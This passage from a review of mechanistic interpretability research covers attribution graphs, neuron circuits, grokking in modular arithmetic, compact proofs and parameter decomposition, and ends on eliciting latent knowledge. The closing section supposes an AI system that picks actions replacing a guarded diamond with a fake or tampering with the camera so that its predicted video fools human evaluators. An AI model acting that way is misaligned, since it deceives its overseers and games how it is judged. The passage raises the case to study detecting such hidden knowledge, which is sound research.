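Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, and they chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. The intervention also holds some activations fixed, which guarantees that certain effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed to match.

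Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. For pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When they changed activations in the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

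### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues questioned whether the transcoder is needed. They looked for circuits made of the original neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using four tasks in which the model must choose the right form of a verb. In one, "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". Another uses phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", where a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. They selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on another 40.

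Let m be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They measured

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

where m₀ is the result when every component has its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing useful remains without it. If m₀ is 0 and the full model scores 4, a circuit that scores 3.6 by itself and leaves 0.4 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

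About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies partly because those studies used the coordinates of a feedforward layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which calculates each neuron's contribution while holding the nonlinear steps fixed, much as attribution graphs do. RelP needs one backward pass, and their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

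The connections were less sparse. A circuit built from the 1,000 most important neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. So even a short list of neurons can have far too many connections for a person to follow.

They also repeated the Dallas example in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

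These results suggest that researchers don't need a replacement model to find a small set of components that controls a simple behaviour. Using neurons also avoids error nodes and the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 9 billion parameters.

The results don't show that neurons are as good as cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse on all their measures, but they had set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't the same as tracing a graph through all the neurons. They compared neurons numerically with SAEs, but compared only the groups in their Dallas circuit with those in the transcoder version. A small circuit is also useful only if people can interpret its neurons, and whether they can is still disputed.

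### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs can miss the most interesting part of a computation because they take the attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attended to that token because it follows "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could explain this step in a two-layer model in 2021. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question, the graph may show it copying the letter "B" without showing how it found the right option.

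The indirect-object circuit has roughly the opposite gap. Wang and colleagues explained why heads attend to "Mary" but left the feedforward layers unexplained. Using neurons doesn't solve the problem of explaining attention, since RelP also holds the attention patterns fixed.

Error nodes can hide a computation completely. In one example, Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and it may answer because something has suppressed them.

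Each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together, which makes the overall network hard to interpret.

The method worked better when researchers looked only at features active in additions of two numbers below 100. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the size of the sum on one path and uses the 6 and 9 on another to work out the last digit, 5. The connections between these features mostly made sense across thousands of sums, but researchers could not fully predict the effects of interventions. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 should then have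 given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91.

### Less work per graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing the explanation can take longer. At an hour and a half each, reading 1,000 graphs would take 1,500 hours.

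More people can now do this work because Anthropic has released *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding circuits in open models. It computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to test them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups have also published replications and extensions of the original work.

Arora and colleagues considered their neuron circuits too large for people to read easily, and said the field needed better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. In 2026 they followed up with ADAG, which traces a circuit and describes it automatically. They say it largely addresses these problems.

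## Has any trained network been understood completely?

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt and leaves out much of what a large model does. Researchers have come closer to a complete explanation with small networks that do a single kind of arithmetic, and several teams have claimed to understand such networks fully. Much of their work has held up, but later researchers found steps that the first accounts had not explained, as well as similar networks that solve the same problem differently.

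### Grokking

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a single block to add with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

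The network quickly learned to answer all the training pairs correctly but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late and sudden improvement grokking. Memorizing the training answers doesn't help with new pairs, so by then the network must have found a general method.

### Adding angles

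The method that Nanda and colleagues recovered places each number on a circle and adds the angles. The network's embeddings contain the sine and cosine of each input's angle, which is w times the number. The attention and feedforward layers then combine them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

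The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the network can store them as fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. For a = 7 and b = 8, the angles are 210 and 240 degrees. The cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. For c = 3, the angle is 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1, so the score is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The answers 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and the answer opposite 3 on the clock, 9, scores −1.

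With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different step sizes. Adding a second circle to the clock, with steps of 150 degrees, gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The trained network mainly used five circles, each with its own frequency w.

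### How well the account fits

A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each pair). When Nanda and colleagues used this sum in place of the real scores, the loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. This suggests that the unexplained 5% was mostly noise or left over from memorization, rather than a part of the method they had overlooked.

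They also removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, but removing any other did no harm. They then found ten directions in the feedforward layer's activations that carry the sines and cosines of w(a + b). When they removed those directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

The account is less complete for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%, but this test left the other 79 neurons unchanged.

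Knowing the final method also let the team track how it developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorized. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to use the five frequencies for the training pairs, but accuracy on new pairs remained low because the memorized answers still interfered. That accuracy rose suddenly only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

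### Weights from a formula

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, went a step further and wrote down weights that solve the problem without any training. His network is simpler than the transformer. It has no attention or biases, and its hidden neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. For inputs n and m and modulus p, hidden neuron k computes

(cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂))²

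and its output weight for the answer q is

cos(2πkq/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The offsets φ₁ and φ₂ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. To see why this works, call the two angles inside the square A and B. Then

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½·cos 2A + ½·cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight produces a term in which the random offsets cancel:

½·cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

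For the right answer, this term is ½ for every neuron, so the terms add up. For a wrong answer, the terms are positive for some frequencies and negative for others, so their sum is close to zero. All the other terms still contain random offsets, so they mostly cancel too. The solution is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number of neurons grows.

Gromov then checked whether training finds the same solution, and found that the weights in trained networks were periodic and φ₃ was usually close to φ₁ + φ₂. The match isn't exact because training adjusts the offsets so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance. A trained network therefore needs fewer neurons than the formula. His networks also grokked without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or another form of regularization. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended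 the formula to sums of more than two numbers and found similar weights in trained networks.

Gromov had no formula for modular multiplication, and other researchers found that networks trained on it seemed to use nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the networks were analyzed. With a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In the paper, arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size showed that the multiplication network uses only a few frequencies and adds angles, as the other networks do.

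### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether other networks trained on modular addition also add angles. Using a modulus of 59, it compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention proportions were constant. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the ordinary transformer used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the clock, while the other used a method it calls the pizza.

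The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do because attention weights depend on the input. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and doubles its angle. For 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network can double an angle without multiplying because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

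The two methods give different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The pairs 7 and 8, and 5 and 10, both add to 3 on the clock. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs, but the pizza method gives it 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second. When the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, or 2 and 8, the midpoint is always the centre, so it doesn't reveal the sum. Networks that use the pizza method compensate by combining several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

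Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tested only the clock formula could have taken 75% as rough confirmation that the network used the clock method, although it was using a different one.

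These results limit how far the explanation of the original network applies, but they don't contradict it. Zhong and colleagues mixed constant attention with ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that learned the clock and those that learned the pizza. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. Many of the networks they trained used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had clearly circular embeddings, and with two to four layers only 6% to 12% did. The cut-off was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since argued that the different solutions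 share one abstract algorithm.

### Two explanations for networks that combine permutations

A second much-studied task is combining permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as a single permutation. The network takes two permutations as input and must output the result. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and keeps the other 8,640 for testing.

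*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the matrices for the two inputs a and b, and then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a possible answer c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal. In the simplest version, this sum counts how many of the five objects end up back where they started. The score is 5 if c is right and at most 3 if c is wrong, because a wrong answer leaves at least two objects out of place.

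Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the diagonal adds up to 2·cos(w(a + b − c)). The trained network used smaller matrices than the simplest version, along with a second pattern indicating whether a permutation consists of an odd or even number of swaps. Together, the two patterns explained 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and using only them reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues said they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that networks learn on such tasks, although which of these circuits a network learned varied between training runs.

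Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* to have completely reverse-engineered networks trained on the same task, but they described a different algorithm. In their account, the network finds the answer by elimination. Each neuron is associated with a set of permutations, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron is nearly inactive when the combined permutation belongs to its set. Otherwise it is active and raises the scores of the answers outside the set.

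An idealized example shows how hard it is to distinguish the two accounts by their outputs. Suppose there are 25 such neurons, one for each object and position, and each is either on or off. The right permutation belongs to five of the sets, so 20 neurons are on, and each adds a point to the right answer. A wrong answer loses a point for each object it misplaces, and it must misplace at least two, so it gets at most 18. Every possible answer scores exactly 15 points higher than it does in the matrix account.

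In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the descriptions by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues were both true of individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not specified how active a neuron should be when the result lies outside its set, and they had ignored the biases.

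Wu and colleagues describe a circuit as relying on a small set of vectors that permutations rearrange among themselves, with a neuron for every pair of these vectors. The most common circuit uses five vectors and so needs 25 neurons. A circuit based on different matrices of the same size needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. This difference in the number of neurons explains why networks learn the first kind much more often, which earlier accounts had not explained.

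The team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the elimination account could not describe correctly, and got results in the same direction as before. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the account.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which requires a proof that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every input would prove this, but the proof would be extremely long. Someone who understands the network should be able to take shortcuts, and a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a guaranteed accuracy closer to the real one.

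Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no feedforward layer, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The team then wrote 102 kinds of proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees. These are the average results for three of them:

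| Proof | Operations needed | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking three numbers together | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average of its inputs. For example, if the network is right on (12, 12, 60, 31) and (25, 25, 60, 31), it must also be right on (12, 25, 60, 31). The third proof treats parts of the computation separately and assumes they combine in the worst possible way. It also uses the fact that some parts barely change with certain inputs. Without that fact, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

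Small unexplained parts of a network can make a proof about it useless. The table of weights that determines attention has one dominant pattern, which gives larger numbers more attention. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with it loses very little. But the table is a product of several smaller tables, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately, they had to allow for the leftovers combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

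The same thing happens in a simple sum. If 1,000 leftover terms each have a size of 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

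Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation treats all pairs of inputs alike, so they could check an idealized version of each network with a single run and then bound how far the real network could differ from it. This took about a third of the time needed to try every input. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed no accuracy for roughly half. The elimination account gave no useful guarantee for any of them.

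When Wu and colleagues investigated the failures, they found that many of these networks did deviate from their explanation, for example because some necessary neurons were missing. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and say they discovered this gap in their understanding by trying to write the proofs. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence about an explanation than a good one, because the explanation may be right and the proof too pessimistic.

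### What stands in the way of larger networks

Researchers set different standards for understanding a network "completely", so the largest one that anyone has completely understood is hard to name. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has roughly 230,000 weights, going by the dimensions they report, and the networks in Gross and colleagues' proofs have about 8,300. A language model with eight billion parameters is some 35,000 times as large as Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

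Recent similar claims still concern networks trained on one mathematical task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* is one example, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) is another. The latter found the same trigonometric identities in a network that answers addition problems by generating an image. Barez and colleagues describe the earlier work on modular arithmetic as a study of toy models and list complete mechanistic understanding as a research direction, not something the field has achieved for larger models.

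Part of the obstacle is the amount of manual work. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of it to explain a network that performs one task, and a language model has many circuits for much harder tasks. The results on clocks and pizzas suggest that some of this work would have to be redone for each new network. Leftover errors are also likely to be a bigger problem in deeper networks, where they can accumulate over more layers. Gross and colleagues had not yet tried their method on feedforward layers. Wu and colleagues included a feedforward layer, but only in networks with a single hidden layer.

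The arithmetic tasks are also easier to study than language because researchers can list every input with its correct answer, and mathematicians had already worked out the relevant theory of rotations and permutations. A compact proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and nobody has written one for most uses of language models.

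## Can a network's weights be divided into separate mechanisms?

The networks that researchers have explained most fully each do one kind of arithmetic. A language model does many things with the same weights, so to explain it piece by piece, researchers first have to decide what the pieces are. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found some pieces of an image network by reading its weights directly. Since 2025, they have trained programs to find the pieces, and the most thorough result so far is for a language model with 67 million parameters.

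### Reading the weights by hand

In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues followed up on the curve detectors in InceptionV1 with a detailed study of the circuit that produces them. They traced the grids of weights between neurons from simple edge detectors through line detectors to curve detectors. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so an explanation for one orientation largely covers the others.

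Their handwritten weights covered this whole chain. If they had missed an essential step, the resulting neurons would probably not have behaved like the originals. The test shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves, but the trained circuit may also do other things.

This approach depends on neurons that already have clear roles. If a neuron does several jobs, each of its weights may belong to several mechanisms.

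### One matrix, several divisions

Suppose a layer has no biases or ReLU, and its weights are

W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Let u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. Then

W = 3uuᵀ + vvᵀ

where uuᵀ is the table of products of u's entries with each other. The first part responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. But with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), it is equally true that

W = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ

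Now the layer seems to copy each input to its own output and then add the sum of the inputs to both outputs. We could also divide W into its columns, (2, 1)e₁ᵀ + (1, 2)e₂ᵀ, with one part for each input. All three sums equal W exactly, so we can't tell from the weights alone which is right.

One way to choose is to count how many parts the layer needs for the inputs it receives:

| Division | Input (1, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
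|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies and a shared sum | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Columns | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The division that needs the fewest parts depends on the inputs. It is the columns if only one input is ever on at a time, and the sum and difference if the inputs are always equal or opposite.

### Letting a program choose the parts

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called parameter decomposition. They looked for components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. They reasoned that the best description of a network's mechanisms is the shortest accurate one. A list of every neuron would also be accurate, but needlessly long, and many of the neurons would be polysemantic.

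For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers. A single component can span those layers because it has a value for every weight in the network, though most of the values may be zero. Removing the component should not change the output on text that doesn't use the fact.

The attribution-based version used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. It then ran the network with only the top few components and adjusted them until the output matched the original network's. This method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. In the toy model of superposition, each component came to hold the weights for one feature.

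The method was impractical for larger networks, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every component was as large as the network itself, so 1,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would contain 67 billion parameters. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and the method relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to which components affect a network's output.

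The stochastic version uses much smaller components. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, one component takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

Instead of using gradients, an auxiliary network predicts each component's causal importance, g, for the current input. The program then multiplies the component by

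m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. Training penalizes changes in the output. It also penalizes high values of g, because otherwise the auxiliary network could simply call every component important. This version worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones that the attribution-based version could not manage.

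### Why the removals are adversarial

Suppose a network uses a single weight of 1 on both English and French text. A program could divide that weight into components of 1 for English, 1 for French and a leftover −1. These add up to 1, and one component is enough to give the right result on either language. The division suggests two specialized mechanisms, although the network has only one general mechanism.

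When both language components are present and the leftover is absent, the weight becomes 2. The French component is therefore not irrelevant to English text, because its presence changes the weight. Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once would not have revealed this problem.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore set four criteria:

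- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

No program can test every combination of removals, and testing random ones can miss serious faults. Many small effects can nearly cancel in a random combination but add up in the worst one, like the leftover errors in compact proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained with random removals alone, deliberately chosen removals could make the output worse than random.

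Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also trains against an opponent that searches for the most damaging combination it can find. An unrestricted opponent would make the test too strict, because the small effects might be harmless interference that it could exploit by tailoring the combination to a single text. When evaluating a decomposition, the team therefore makes the opponent use the same combination for a whole batch of texts. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

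They also added a penalty on components that matter very often, because a component of the form uvᵀ isn't necessarily simple. For example, it can combine two unrelated mechanisms that read the same direction.

### A language model in about 10,000 components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, and left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The program could use 38,912 components but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token.

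They then measured how well the model predicted text with different parts of the decomposition. The last column shows how much of the original training would have produced an equally good model:

| Components used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

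The components that matter at each token therefore leave out much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition also fell well short of the third criterion. The opponent's search moved the model's predictions to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps.

The team compared the components with transcoders, the networks that imitate feedforward layers. With standard training, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the components did for the same number of active parts. The components lost this advantage when the team trained the transcoders as it had trained the components, to match the model's final output. The best of these transcoders did better than the components, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs contained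 errors from earlier transcoders. The components raised it by 0.3 to 0.4 with or without such errors. We would expect this consistency because the components are parts of the model's actual weights.

The components also showed little feature splitting. As the number of available components increased eightfold, the program kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a stricter count than the one above. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their extra features.

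Different training runs still found different components. The directions that components read and wrote had an average similarity of about 0.5 with their closest match in another run, compared with 0.8 for standard transcoders that each imitate one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many equally good decompositions exist. If so, a component may describe a real part of the network's computation without belonging to a uniquely correct set of mechanisms.

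### Attention spread over several heads

Attribution graphs usually take attention patterns as given. Parameter decomposition can help explain them, because it also divides the tables that produce queries and keys. For a query token with vector x and an earlier token with vector y, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of components:

score = Σ (x·q) × s(d) × (k·y)

Here q and k are the directions that the query and key components read, and s(d) is how well the two match in that head when the tokens are d positions apart.

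Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of components, active on nearly every token, that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads of the model's second layer. Removing the pair's query component greatly reduced this attention in all of those heads, while removing any other query component had little effect. One of the layer's six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head and study it by itself.

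Another query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when it can match a key component for "it" or "there" earlier in the text, as in "there is". The pair works mostly in one head and partly in another. It can also wrongly make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Researchers could miss mechanisms like these by studying heads one at a time, although these examples come from one layer of a small model.

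### Six components or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components responsible. When the only requirement was that the chosen components predict "her", six were enough, and the probability rose to 90%. Four of them carry information about "princess" forward, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

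The six components are an incomplete explanation, because they don't include whatever keeps the model from predicting other words. When the opponent could add back any of the other components, wholly or partly, the probability fell below 0.05%. When the team required the explanation to withstand such changes, it grew to 150 components, and even then the opponent could lower the probability to 44%.

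They traced the two main paths through the larger graph but did not try to explain all of it. One component on the "princess" path still seems polysemantic, since it responds to both female names and some scientific contexts. Many earlier circuit studies also looked for small sets of parts that are sufficient for a task, so their circuits may be incomplete in the same way.

### A hand edit

Because each component reads one direction and writes another, researchers can try to change what it does by replacing either direction. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

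They compared the hand edit with using LoRA, a standard technique, to train a small correction to the same matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA changed the model's other predictions less than the hand edit did. With ten, it did better than the hand edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. The training examples were places where the emoticon component mattered, so LoRA also benefited from the decomposition.

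The team says it picked this case because the model happened to have several components that deal only with emoticons. ROME's edits are also rank-one, but ROME has to compute a new key for each subject. Here the decomposition supplied the direction, so the researchers had some idea in advance of when the edit would take effect.

### Limits on size and detail

The decomposed model is tiny by current standards, but finding its components required an auxiliary network to predict which ones are important on each input. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model itself. Nobody has decomposed the auxiliary network, although its predictions determine which components count as important.

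The components also don't amount to an algorithm. The team's graphs show how strongly one component influences another on a particular text, but nobody can compute the model's output from a graph alone. That would require knowing how components interact in the nonlinear steps, which the team has only begun to study.

A mechanism that spans several matrices also remains split into separate components. The team developed a way to group components that matter at the same time, but rarely used it. This method can't group the parts of a mechanism if they act at different tokens, as the parts of an induction head may.

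### Training networks to be readable

Another option is to train a network whose weights are easier to divide in the first place. Bilinear layers do this by replacing the usual nonlinear function with a product of two weighted sums. Any output of such a layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and people can write its weights as a symmetric table. If that table is W from the example above, the output is

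2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 3(u·x)² + (v·x)²

Pearce and colleagues used this in 2025 to study how such layers combine their inputs, without running the layers on any data. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes its bilinear language models as performing on par with ordinary ones. The ambiguity remains, though, because the same output also equals x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂)², and we get the first version only by requiring perpendicular directions.

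In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights had to be zero, leaving far fewer connections to explain. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. One resulting circuit predicts whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task if only the circuit is removed.

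On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But at a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were less capable, and they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's capability. Larger models offered a better compromise between capability and readability, but the team could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team also had early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, which would make the approach useful for existing models.

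Oskin instead changes what the units compute. Each feedforward unit combines two values between 0 and 1, A and B, as "A and B" or "A and not B". To make a value v clearly on or off, training penalizes v(1 − v), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The average penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the average of v. A unit that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but so does a unit that is always 0. Oskin found that a strong penalty turned units into useless constants, and fixed this by requiring each value to vary by a minimum amount.

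In the resulting model, 78% of the values in the feedforward layers and 50% of those that attention passes along were clearly on or off and depended on the context. Oskin reports that the model performs as well as a conventional one. A value can be clearly on or off and still respond to unrelated things, so the 78% doesn't measure how much of the model people understand. Only about half of the feedforward values had an effect that matched a recognizable category of words, and the model still spread abstract concepts over many units.

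A further penalty on units that are active together reduced this spreading. One concept that had involved 562 units moved to a single unit, and ordinary prediction did not get worse. Sharing units may help a model handle new combinations of concepts, and Oskin has not yet measured whether the penalty weakens that ability.

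## Can a network's internals reveal what it does not say?

A language model that repeats the myth that bats are blind may still contain the correct information, but researchers would have to look for it in the activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why a method that seems to find this information may have learned something else.

### Two reporters

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and a program picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network has to account for the swap or the tampering, so its activations should contain information that the video doesn't show.

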